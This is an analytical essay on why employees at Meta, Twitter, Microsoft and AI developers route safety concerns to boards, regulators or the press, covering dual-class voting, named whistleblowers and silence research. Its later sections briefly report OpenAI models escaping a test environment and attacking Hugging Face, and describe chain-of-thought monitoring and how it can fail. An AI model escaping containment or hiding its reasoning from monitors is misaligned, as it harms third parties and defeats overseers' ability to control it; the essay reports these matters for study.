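OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss their chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last. Boards at other technology companies have been weak for different reasons. At Facebook, now Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg holds enough votes to replace any director who opposes him. At Twitter, according to its former head of security, the directors had power over the chief executive but received a misleading account of the company's security. An accurate letter to Twitter's board might therefore have changed a decision, whereas a letter to Facebook's board would have had to persuade Zuckerberg, and an employee could write to him directly.

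### How 13% of the shares carry 61% of the votes

Meta is a *controlled company*, meaning that one person or group holds enough votes to choose the board. It has two kinds of ordinary share. Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten, as the shareholder coalition ICCR explains. The share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, give the following totals for April 24, 2026:

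| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Proportion of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,196 million | 1 | 2,196 million | 39% |
| B | 342 million | 10 | 3,424 million | 61% |

Meta's Class B stock makes up only 13% of its shares, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of it, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal listed by the investor network PRI. If every other shareholder voted against him, he would still win by about 61% to 39%.

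On the April figures, Zuckerberg could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, and still outvote everyone else combined. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and when their owner sells them they generally turn into Class A shares, which carry one. But someone whose Class B shares make up just over one-eleventh of all shares, or 9.1%, still has a majority of the votes if the rest are Class A.

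Meta's directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Altman needed a staff revolt to return, whereas Zuckerberg could use his votes to elect different directors. Meta's directors still owe legal duties to all shareholders, and stock exchange rules require even a controlled company to have an independent audit committee. An engineer with evidence of false accounts would therefore have good reason to write to that committee, but one who thinks a lawful product is harming people would be asking the directors to overrule Zuckerberg, who chooses them.

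Other shareholders have tried to change this. Supporters of a proposal to give every share one vote say it had 84% support among outside shareholders in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. That is presumably an estimate, since Meta doesn't publish results by share class. On the 2026 figures, 84% of the Class A votes would still be only about 33% of the total. Barchart (2026) reported that shareholders "rejected" a slate of outside proposals at Meta's 2026 annual meeting, but the result shows little about what the others wanted because one person holds about 61% of the votes.

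### What did Haugen raise inside Facebook?

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 after a close friend came to believe conspiracy theories online. Her team worked on political misinformation in places that Facebook's outside fact-checkers didn't cover. In the WBUR radio interview *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023), she said she realised within a couple of months that the job was impossible, because Facebook didn't treat anything as false unless those fact-checkers had reviewed it.

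Most of the concerns Haugen is known to have raised internally were about staffing. After the mass killings of Rohingya in Myanmar, Facebook had set up a special inbox where human rights groups could report emergencies. Haugen's team found that nobody had maintained it and that bringing it up to date would take six months. Before the 2020 US election, by her account, staff listed 60 areas where the platform might be vulnerable, rated about 50 of them red, and had enough people to work on 10.

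Frances Haugen told British legislators that she "flagged repeatedly" that critical teams had too few people, according to UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). At Facebook, she was told that the company achieved unimaginable things with fewer resources than anyone would think possible. She later moved to a counterespionage team that could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. She saw things there that made her worry about national security, but she had no idea how to escalate them.

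Haugen is best known for disclosing Facebook's research on teenagers and Instagram, but there is no sign that she had complained about this inside the company. At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing recorded in *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Senator Edward Markey asked whether she had raised it with her supervisors. She replied that she hadn't worked on teenage mental health and that anyone in the company could read the research.

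Haugen's answers help explain why AIWI is inconsistent about whether she tried internal channels first. She complained internally about understaffing, but she seems to have taken the matter that made her famous directly outside the company.

### Why Haugen went to the SEC, Congress and a newspaper

Haugen told the Senate in October 2021 that she gave up on reform from within when Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the department that had worked to protect the 2020 election. Facebook said it had spread the department's duties across other teams. Haugen called the decision a betrayal of the people who had done the work. About three-quarters of her next group of seven had come from Civic Integrity, and all seven left it within the same six weeks, some for other jobs at Facebook.

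Frances Haugen told WBUR that she saw three options for an employee who learns of a serious problem. The employee could quit, perhaps leaving a memo, or stay and keep trying without enough resources, which Haugen had watched exhaust her colleagues. She chose the third option, getting the public involved, and disclosed about 22,000 pages of documents. She gives a more personal reason, "to be able to sleep at night", in Quartz's *Frances Haugen knew it was time to blow the whistle at Facebook*, an article about her memoir.

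Without the documents, outsiders could not have checked Haugen's claims, and her testimony would have been a former manager's word against Facebook's. She argued that the company kept vital information from the public, governments and its own shareholders. Anyone can study Google's search results, she said, but only Facebook could see how it chose what each user saw.

Each recipient of Haugen's documents could use them differently. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) records that she filed complaints with the SEC and gave documents to the Wall Street Journal. The SEC could investigate whether Facebook had misled investors. Congress could change the law, and Haugen wanted it to create a specialist regulator and hold companies accountable for how their algorithms rank posts. The Journal could interpret the documents and make them public. In her memoir,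 *The Power of One*, Haugen describes one of its reporters, Jeff Horwitz, as her steadiest friend over nine months, who "had believed me when I felt alone at Facebook".

Haugen told British legislators that she could complain to the SEC only because Facebook was a public company, and that she would have had no such option at the privately owned TikTok. She overstated this, since securities law also covers private companies that mislead investors, and OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 while their employer was private. But a private company makes fewer public statements to investors, so its employees have fewer statements they could prove false.

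Haugen didn't mention Facebook's directors as people she could have taken her concerns to in her Senate testimony or her written answers, and no senator asked about them. It is unclear whether she considered writing to them and decided against it, or never thought of it.

Senator Ben Ray Luján asked Frances Haugen whether Facebook had a senior executive who made sure employees' ethical concerns got serious consideration. Haugen said she wasn't aware of one, but that the company was large and the role might exist. In a later written answer to Senator John Thune, she said that while working at Facebook she had "no knowledge of any way" to reach someone who would consider her concerns reliably or independently. She wrote that a bus driver or hospital worker would find a telephone number for safety reports in the break room. She doubted that Facebook staff would trust an internal line even if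 they had one.

Facebook was a listed company, so its audit committee had to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. That procedure didn't cover most of what troubled Haugen, although she could have described some of it as misleading investors, as she did to the SEC. Haugen was an experienced manager with a Harvard business degree, and she still didn't know where to take a safety concern. This suggests that people fail to use the channels because they don't know about them, as well as because they distrust them.

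Haugen's remarks about Zuckerberg give a stronger reason to look beyond the board. She told the senators that he held more than 55% of the votes and that "there is no one currently holding Mark accountable but himself". She also said he had already seen some of the evidence. In April 2020 staff showed him several ways to slow the spread of harmful posts. One was to stop ranking posts by how many comments and reshares they were likely to get as they spread. Haugen said he refused to do this, even in countries at risk of violence, if it reduced "meaningful social interactions", the company's main measure of user activity.

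Haugen and Horwitz guessed that executives protected the measure because bonuses depended on it, but Haugen stressed that this was only their interpretation. Boards normally oversee executive pay, so if they were right, the directors could have tied bonuses to a different measure without dismissing anyone, provided Zuckerberg didn't object.

Facebook had responded to outside pressure before. Haugen wrote to the committee that, according to the documents, the company took targeted action against human trafficking on its platform in 2019 only after Apple threatened to remove its apps. Apple had no vote at Facebook, but it could cut off much of the company's access to iPhone users. Regulators, legislators and advertisers can also put pressure on Facebook regardless of how many shares Zuckerberg holds, so an employee at a controlled company has good reason to approach them instead of its directors.

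### Did Haugen's documents give a false picture?

After the hearing, Zuckerberg wrote a 1,300-word reply (Fortune, 2021) in which he said that Facebook cared deeply about safety and mental health, and that most people at the company did not recognise the "false picture" critics had painted. He asked why Facebook would have built a leading research programme if it wanted to ignore research. He added that it employed more people to fight harmful content than any other company in its field.

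Haugen's main charge was that Facebook's executives hid their researchers' findings and rejected remedies that would have reduced growth. Zuckerberg's question doesn't answer that charge, because Haugen praised the researchers and called the company's research programme one of the best in the industry. His point about staffing is better, though Haugen replied that Facebook also had a far larger network to protect.

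Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, objected during the hearing that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had no direct knowledge of them. She had already said so several times. Her lack of experience in those areas limited her ability to explain the documents, but it didn't make them false.

The objection that the documents needed context was right about one of the most alarming figures. Senator Ted Cruz said Facebook's research had found that 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced their desire to kill themselves to Instagram. Haugen agreed that this accurately described the documents she had read. But the percentages referred only to teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts. If 10% of British teenagers on Instagram had such thoughts, to use an invented figure, 13% of them would be 1.3% of the whole group. That would still be a great many children, but a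 tenth of the number Cruz's wording implied. John Nicolson included the qualification in his question when Haugen appeared before the UK Parliament three weeks later.

A board is better able to avoid this kind of mistake. Directors can ask for the whole study, question the researchers and find out how managers responded, while the public must rely on the pages a whistleblower copied. Facebook could have answered the complaint about context by publishing more of the research, but Haugen said the company had not released everything it knew.

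### Writing to Zuckerberg himself

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's engineering work on user protection until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram. On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified in the Senate, he emailed his concerns directly to Zuckerberg and three other top executives: Sheryl Sandberg, Chris Cox and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. He told them that in a survey, about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

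Béjar said that Zuckerberg never replied. Mosseri met with Béjar and seemed to understand the problem, but Béjar thought the company didn't act on it. In November 2023 he went public through the Wall Street Journal and testified to a Senate subcommittee. Meta responded that many of its staff worked on protecting young people and that it had introduced features to help them.

Zuckerberg and Sandberg were both directors in 2021, so Béjar's email reached the board's two executive members. Nothing in his public account suggests that he also wrote to the outside directors. He may have thought that pointless because Zuckerberg made the final decision. By writing to Zuckerberg, he avoided the risk that managers would soften or stop his message, but he still didn't get the changes he wanted.

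Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, alleged in a lawsuit filed in September 2025 that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that he had warned his superiors and written to Zuckerberg. He also complained to the SEC before Meta dismissed him in February 2025. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. If his account is right, he warned the person with the most power in the company and still didn't get the changes he thought necessary.

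Another Meta case, from 2025, shows why an employee might not bother with internal channels. Leaked company guidelines, about 200 pages long, allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to AIWI, Meta's legal staff, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the guidelines, so an employee who objected might have been complaining to the people who approved them. Meta said the passages were mistaken and removed them. After the leak was reported, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and a Senate investigation began. It is not publicly known whether Meta's directors had seen the document, or whether the source had tried to tell them.

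### What did Twitter's directors hear about security?

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, each of its shares had one vote and nobody held a majority. Its directors could replace the chief executive without fearing that he would vote them out, so what they knew about the company mattered more than what Facebook's directors knew about theirs.

Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and then its chief executive, hired Peiter Zatko as head of security in November 2020, shortly after teenage hackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other well-known people. Zatko, a respected hacker widely known as Mudge, was a senior executive. Parag Agrawal, who succeeded Dorsey in November 2021, dismissed Zatko on January 19, 2022, according to The Stack. Zatko's complaint to US authorities became public that August.

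Zatko says he tried to inform the board. Whistleblower Network News reported that in 2021 he prepared "comprehensive written materials" to educate the directors about what he had found. According to a passage of his complaint published by The Stack, he was instructed not to send them his findings. He also alleges that on December 14, 2021, Agrawal told him to give documents on information security to the board's risk committee that both men knew were false and misleading.

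In January, Zatko tried to warn the committee that executives were ignoring security flaws, according to WHYY's *A former employee accuses Twitter of big security lapses*. It is less clear how much the directors learned. According to a summary of the Washington Post's reporting by NYSSCPA, an accountants' association, Zatko claims that Agrawal fired him after he told board members that protections for sensitive data were weaker than they had heard. If so, some board members did get a more accurate account, but only shortly before he lost his job.

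Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and that his complaint was "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies." It also called the complaint "opportunistic" and said he had designed it to attract attention and harm the company. Twitter had some reason to be suspicious of the timing, because Musk was trying to abandon his agreement to buy the company and could use the allegations in court. But Zatko says he began documenting evidence of fraud in January 2022, three months before Musk made his offer. Musk completed the purchase before the dispute went to trial, so that court never tested Zatko's claims.

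Zatko's account is detailed, but it is one side of a dispute with the executive who dismissed him. A chief executive may also have a proper reason to stop a subordinate from sending material to directors, for instance if it contains errors or lacks other departments' views. No such reason would excuse the alleged instruction to hand over documents that both men knew to be false. If it happened, it was a much worse form of executive filtering than leaving something out, because directors have less reason to ask questions after a reassuring report than after no report at all.

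Haugen accused Facebook of similar conduct, telling the British legislators that it had lied to its Oversight Board about a programme that exempted more than five million prominent users from some of its safety systems. The Oversight Board is separate from the board of directors, but the example suggests that a controlled company may also filter information.

### Which AI developers resemble Meta or Twitter?

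A report to the board leads to change only if an accurate version reaches the directors, they agree with it, and they can make the chief executive comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of these three steps at a controlled company are 80%, 50% and 10%, which gives the report a 4% chance of success. At a company like Twitter, they might be 10%, 50% and 80%, which also gives 4%. If both companies then let employees write directly to directors, so that every report arrives intact, the chance of success rises to 40% at the company like Twitter but only to 5% at the controlled one.

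Among AI developers, Meta has the ownership problem that Haugen described, and xAI is the closest match. xAI is part of SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive and has long controlled most of the votes. But a founder can control a company without hearing about everything that happens in it. In his suit against xAI, Devin Kim alleges that a supervisor blocked safety work that Musk expected the company to do. If Kim is right, telling Musk might have helped, while telling SpaceX's other directors would have helped mainly if they passed it on to him.

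Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, is a less exact match for Meta. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, but neither is chief executive. They could therefore side with a worried researcher against management, which can't happen at Meta, where the controlling shareholder is also chief executive. They could also protect management from every other shareholder. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so the bigger risk there is that concerns are filtered before they reach the board.

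The comparison with Meta applies only loosely to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were designed to avoid control by a founder or by investors alone. A foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic has independent trustees. Altman can't outvote his board as Zuckerberg can, although he regained his job in 2023 with the support of staff and Microsoft after the board fired him. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have better reason than Meta's to hope that directors who agree with their report could act on it.

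Zatko's allegations are more relevant to them. OpenAI's former directors also said they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, and both companies still route most safety concerns through staff or executives. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, became chair of Twitter's in November 2021, shortly before Agrawal allegedly told Zatko to mislead the risk committee. Zatko alleges that executives deceived the directors, and he doesn't accuse Taylor of wrongdoing. But his account suggests that capable, independent directors aren't enough if executives control what they read.

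Twitter's directors worked for its shareholders, so Zatko's strongest argument to them was that bad security exposed the company to losses and legal trouble. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee can also argue that a profitable decision endangers the public, because both companies have public missions that commit them to weighing that danger. But the employee still has to get the argument to the directors, and Zatko says he couldn't do so reliably even though he reported to the chief executive. A junior engineer would have to get it past several more managers.

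## Do employees doubt that a report will change anything?

Even employees who can reach the directors have to believe that the directors will act on a report. In workplace surveys, people cite *futility*, the belief that a report will change nothing, as a reason for silence about as often as they cite fear. AI researchers who resign often describe something similar, but nearly all their complaints are about executives who heard an argument and didn't act on it, rather than about boards.

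### Is futility more common than fear?

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time business students. Thirty-four had at some point kept quiet about a problem they considered important. One woman at a financial firm knew that her boss had already dismissed a colleague's complaint. From that, she concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and make her look bad.

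Detert, Burris and Harrison used answers from 439 full-time workers in a national survey by Cornell University. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Ethics at Work 2024* covered more than 12,000 workers in 16 countries and recorded why some who knew of misconduct hadn't reported it. Nelson's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported* gives the British results from the same survey.

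| Source | Who answered | A report would change nothing | A report would bring harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliken and colleagues | 40 employees, who could give several reasons | 25% | 22.5% feared punishment; 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker" |
| Detert and colleagues | 439 full-time workers | Over 25% | About 20% |
| Institute of Business Ethics | Workers in 16 countries who had not reported misconduct | 34% | 34% |
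| Nelson | British workers in the same survey | 42% | 40% |

Employees cite futility as a reason for staying silent about as often as fear of punishment, or slightly more often. In one multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear, according to research by Burris quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015). But the ranking depends on what counts as fear. The interviewees who dreaded a bad label and the 27.5% who worried about damaging relationships they relied on were also afraid of consequences. Counting everyone who gave at least one of these reasons would probably put fear ahead. Detert and colleagues asked about routine problems and possible improvements, which people may well drop because they aren't worth the effort. It is also easier to tell a researcher "it wouldn't have helped" than "I was afraid".

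The strongest evidence that employees doubt a report will change anything comes from surveys of US government employees. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct in a 1983 survey had not reported it. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done. About 42,000 federal employees answered a later survey for the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). In deciding whether to report, they rated whether their agency would act as more important than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. Saving lives also mattered more to them than punishment or reward. People may overestimate their own courage in surveys, but the result is relevant to AI researchers because some of them believe that a mistake by their employer could kill a great many people.

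Silence can also have little to do with fear. *International differences in employee silence motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 8,222 people in 33 countries and measured fear and resignation separately. According to a summary by BI Norwegian Business School (2021), employees were more likely to keep quiet in cultures that accept large differences in status, but fear of offending powerful people did not explain their silence. Employees there tended to conform, avoid conflict and trust the hierarchy.

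The most useful finding for understanding the choice between a board and a newspaper comes from *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), which combined the results of 162 papers. It found that speaking up and holding back are only weakly related (a correlation of −0.15), so the same person can raise some problems and keep quiet about others. It also compared two influences on this behaviour: *perceived impact*, the belief that speaking up will change something, and *psychological safety*, the belief that it won't bring punishment.

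Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the research, reports that employees' belief that speaking up would make a difference accounted for 67% of the explained variation in speaking up, and psychological safety for 28%. For holding back, the figures were 11% and 85%. A study that followed the same employees for six months gave similar results. If this pattern holds at AI companies, an anonymous hotline should lead employees to hold back fewer concerns, but those who expect a report to change nothing would still have little reason to write one.

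All of this research is about speaking up inside an organisation, usually to a boss. Most people who think speaking up is pointless say nothing to anyone. As in the earlier worked example, an employee who sees no point in reporting internally goes public only if they also expect outsiders to achieve more.

### What happened when Shane Jones reported Microsoft's image generator?

In a survey of 6,000 employees in one Microsoft business unit, 17.5% said they never spoke up to their managers, and another 47.1% said they did so on no more than five of 15 topics, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win*. Shane Jones, a software engineering manager with six years at Microsoft, was much more persistent in raising concerns.

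In late 2023 Jones was testing Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that relied on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He found that it could produce harmful images from innocent prompts. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. He warned Microsoft internally that December, according to Windows Central. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that the company advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did.

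Jones then published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn. O'Brien reported that, by Jones's account, a manager passed on an order from Microsoft's lawyers to take the post down, and Jones reluctantly complied. So the first board he is known to have addressed was another company's. This made some sense, because Microsoft had referred him to OpenAI. But it was a very bad time to ask OpenAI's board for help with an image generator, because the company had reinstated Sam Altman and replaced most of its directors only weeks before.

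Jones also repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. The Android app was rated "E for Everyone". Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* includes Jones's statement that Microsoft "refused that recommendation" to withdraw the tool. He also took his concerns to Washington state's attorney general and met US Senate staff in February 2024.

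On March 6, 2024, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers. He asked the directors for an independent investigation, including into how Microsoft was marketing the tool. He published the letter to the commission on LinkedIn, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft employee*. The news channel CNBC broke the story that day and had generated similar images itself, so readers didn't have to rely on his word.

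Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's work, was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him. By then he had spent three months trying to get the problem fixed, so the advice sounds hollow. But it isn't clear which internal channels he had used, and Microsoft may have meant a formal process he had skipped.

Within two days of CNBC's report, Microsoft had begun blocking several of the prompts that the article named. AIWI records that the company later updated some of the tool's safety features but never took it off the market, and that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. Of the six whistleblowers AIWI names, only Jones was still working for the same company when AIWI published his case.

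### Did the board letter or the publicity produce the change?

The timing alone doesn't show whether the directors or the publicity prompted a fix, because Jones wrote to the directors, wrote to the regulator and went public on the same day. If he had written to the board in January and gone to the press in March, whether a fix came in January or March would have suggested which one prompted it.

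The details of Microsoft's fix are better evidence of what prompted it than the date is, and they suggest it was publicity rather than Jones's letter to the board. Microsoft blocked prompts that had appeared in a news article, as a company would if it wanted reporters to stop reproducing the pictures. Jones had asked the directors for something bigger, and there is no public sign that they ordered an investigation. Boards also rarely consider a letter and reach a decision within two days.

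Publicity is only one possible explanation. A single director could have called an executive that afternoon, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sat on the board himself. Engineers may already have been working on the filters because of Jones's earlier reports. Microsoft may also have taken warning from Google, which had just suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after a public outcry.

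Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain why Microsoft waited three months. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT, which also used OpenAI's image model, already had safeguards that dealt with many of the faults in Microsoft's tool. So some fixes were available, and Microsoft adopted a few of them after the story came out.

A colleague watching this would reasonably have learned that a news report gets faster results than a complaint to a manager. The case shows much less about boards, because it was managers and lawyers whom Jones had found it futile to approach. He gave Microsoft's directors no time to respond before he published his letter, so he must have thought they would do nothing without outside pressure, or that a public letter would be harder for them to ignore.

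### Leike and Saunders at OpenAI

Jan Leike had far more influence inside his company than Jones did. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised this *superalignment* team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Without computing power, a safety team can't run experiments on large models.

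*AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that they had finally reached a breaking point. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it. Leike then took almost the same job at Anthropic.

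OpenAI could say in its defence that it had promised the computing power over four years, and most of that time remained. Budgets also change, and other teams needed the same chips. But a team that has to finish its research before a dangerous system exists can't easily wait until the fourth year for its computing power.

A board could have checked Leike's complaint more easily than most safety concerns, because directors don't need to understand machine learning to compare the computing power a team has received with a published promise. For the team's first few months, they could have asked Sutskever, who was also a director. He lost his board seat after the crisis of November 2023, and neither he nor Leike has publicly described raising the shortage with the board. Leike clearly thought further argument with the executives was futile. He may have thought the same of the board, particularly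 after it failed to remove Altman, but he didn't say so in the posts announcing his departure.

William Saunders, who had worked on superalignment at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions by itself about AI that matches human abilities. In his view, it had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of testing them rigorously. He also said that for long periods its security had been so weak that hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the controls and taken its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

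Saunders was mostly predicting that OpenAI's habits would be too weak for the systems it was going to build. He didn't base this on a particular report that someone had turned down, so his testimony is weaker evidence that internal reports fail. A good response to any single report might not have kept him at the company, because fixing one security hole wouldn't have convinced him that OpenAI would be careful with a much more dangerous model later.

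### Leavers in 2025 and 2026

Some employees who left later sound more like Saunders than Jones. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who left OpenAI in February 2026, wrote in the New York Times that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Her immediate objection was to advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same month. His farewell letter said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. Both had lost confidence in how their employer made decisions, but neither is known to have asked the board to change a decision.

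Staff who worked on safety at xAI had warned management that the company's chatbot could produce sexual images of children, and AIWI says the company did not act on their concerns. AIWI also says xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would have struggled to get anything fixed even with a sympathetic manager.

Other departures are harder to interpret. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes his exit as part of a long series of safety departures. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the Right to Warn letter for damaging trust between colleagues, left around the same time. People change jobs for many reasons, including better offers and exhaustion, so counting every safety researcher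 who leaves as a protester would exaggerate the problem. A resignation shows that someone thought reporting was futile only if they give that as a reason.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The company had recently disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reported reason for disbanding the team was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

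OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on August 18, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

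The two accounts differ on whether people who work in different groups but report to the same head of safety still make up a team. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and no one appears to have lost a job. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

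Brockman's explanation is plausible. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can find problems earlier than a separate team that sees the model just before launch. They may also get problems fixed more easily because they know the engineers. Constantin objected that no single team now has a full view of the risks. This matters for dangers that span subjects, such as a model that could break into a laboratory's computers and use what it found there to design a pathogen. An engineer worried about that would have to persuade two groups, each of which could think the problem was mainly the other's.

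The July merger would put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. When two departments have separate heads who disagree about a launch, someone above them both has to settle it, so the argument is more likely to reach the chief executive or the board. A single executive in charge of both could settle it first, which may be quicker but adds to the executive filtering that already limits what directors hear.

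OpenAI has closed or broken up similar groups before, including the superalignment team in 2024. CTech reports that its "AGI readiness" and "mission alignment" teams also ended. Each time, some employees lost the colleagues they would naturally have gone to with a concern. That could discourage even an employee who believes the company still cares about safety. One source told the Financial Times about "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. But one anonymous remark can't show how thousands of people feel, and it wasn't about the board.

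### When is a concern ignored, and when is it only rejected?

Executives could fairly object to much of this evidence, because a company can consider a warning and decide against it without ignoring anyone. Safety researchers disagree about which risks are serious, so even a very careful company will reject many of their warnings. Those rejections alone don't show that reporting is futile.

A rejection deserves some respect if a person with the authority to act looked at the evidence and gave the employee a reason. Microsoft probably met part of this test when Jones asked it to withdraw Copilot Designer, because it received his findings before refusing, though it isn't known what reasons it gave. Ordering him to delete his letter to OpenAI's board was different, because Microsoft was then stopping him from raising the problem with someone else. Facebook also answered Frances Haugen's complaints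 about understaffing, though "we achieve more with less" was a poor answer.

OpenAI publicly agreed that Leike's team needed a large share of its computing power but then didn't provide it, so he was neither ignored nor openly refused. Winning an argument and then seeing nothing happen probably makes speaking up feel more futile than an honest refusal would. The xAI safety staff come closest to having been ignored, if AIWI's account is right. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg ignored Arturo Béjar's email, but the head of Instagram heard him out. The distinction between being ignored and being refused doesn't really apply to Saunders, Hitzig and Sharma, who had lost faith in how their companies made decisions.

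The difference also affects how strong a reason the employee has to go public. An employee refused by a manager can still appeal to the board, because directors can overrule managers. If the directors have studied the evidence and refused, an employee who goes to the press is asking the public to overrule the whole company, and needs a better argument. None of the people in these cases is known to have received such a refusal. They had learned from managers and executives that reports achieve little, and those who thought about the board at all seem to have assumed that it would respond the same way.

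Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's directors respond to reports, but the board acted on Sutskever's memo and, by Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, on his own security memo too. These cases suggest that an employee there had more reason to worry about what would happen after a report than about whether directors would listen.

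## What happened when dismissed OpenAI researchers wrote to its oversight bodies?

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. On October 8 they published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter therefore went to a board committee and the public at the same time. Balesni says he had also been discussing his work with directors while he was employed. OpenAI replied publicly the next day, but the reply came from the company, not the committee.

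### What the three were working on

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People and other programs can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The three researchers had co-written a July 2025 paper arguing that monitoring this reasoning can help detect risks but is imperfect and may be fragile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). A company can lose this check altogether if it builds a model that does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read.

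Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and colleagues also credit her with coining "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made popular.

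All three researchers had been outspoken. On September 10 Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI dismissed Korbak about three weeks later.

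### The researchers' explanations

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini. In the letter, the three add that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during it. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

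Balesni has similarly said that OpenAI dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The letter defends him in more detail than the others, stating that he coordinated the cross-company work with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.

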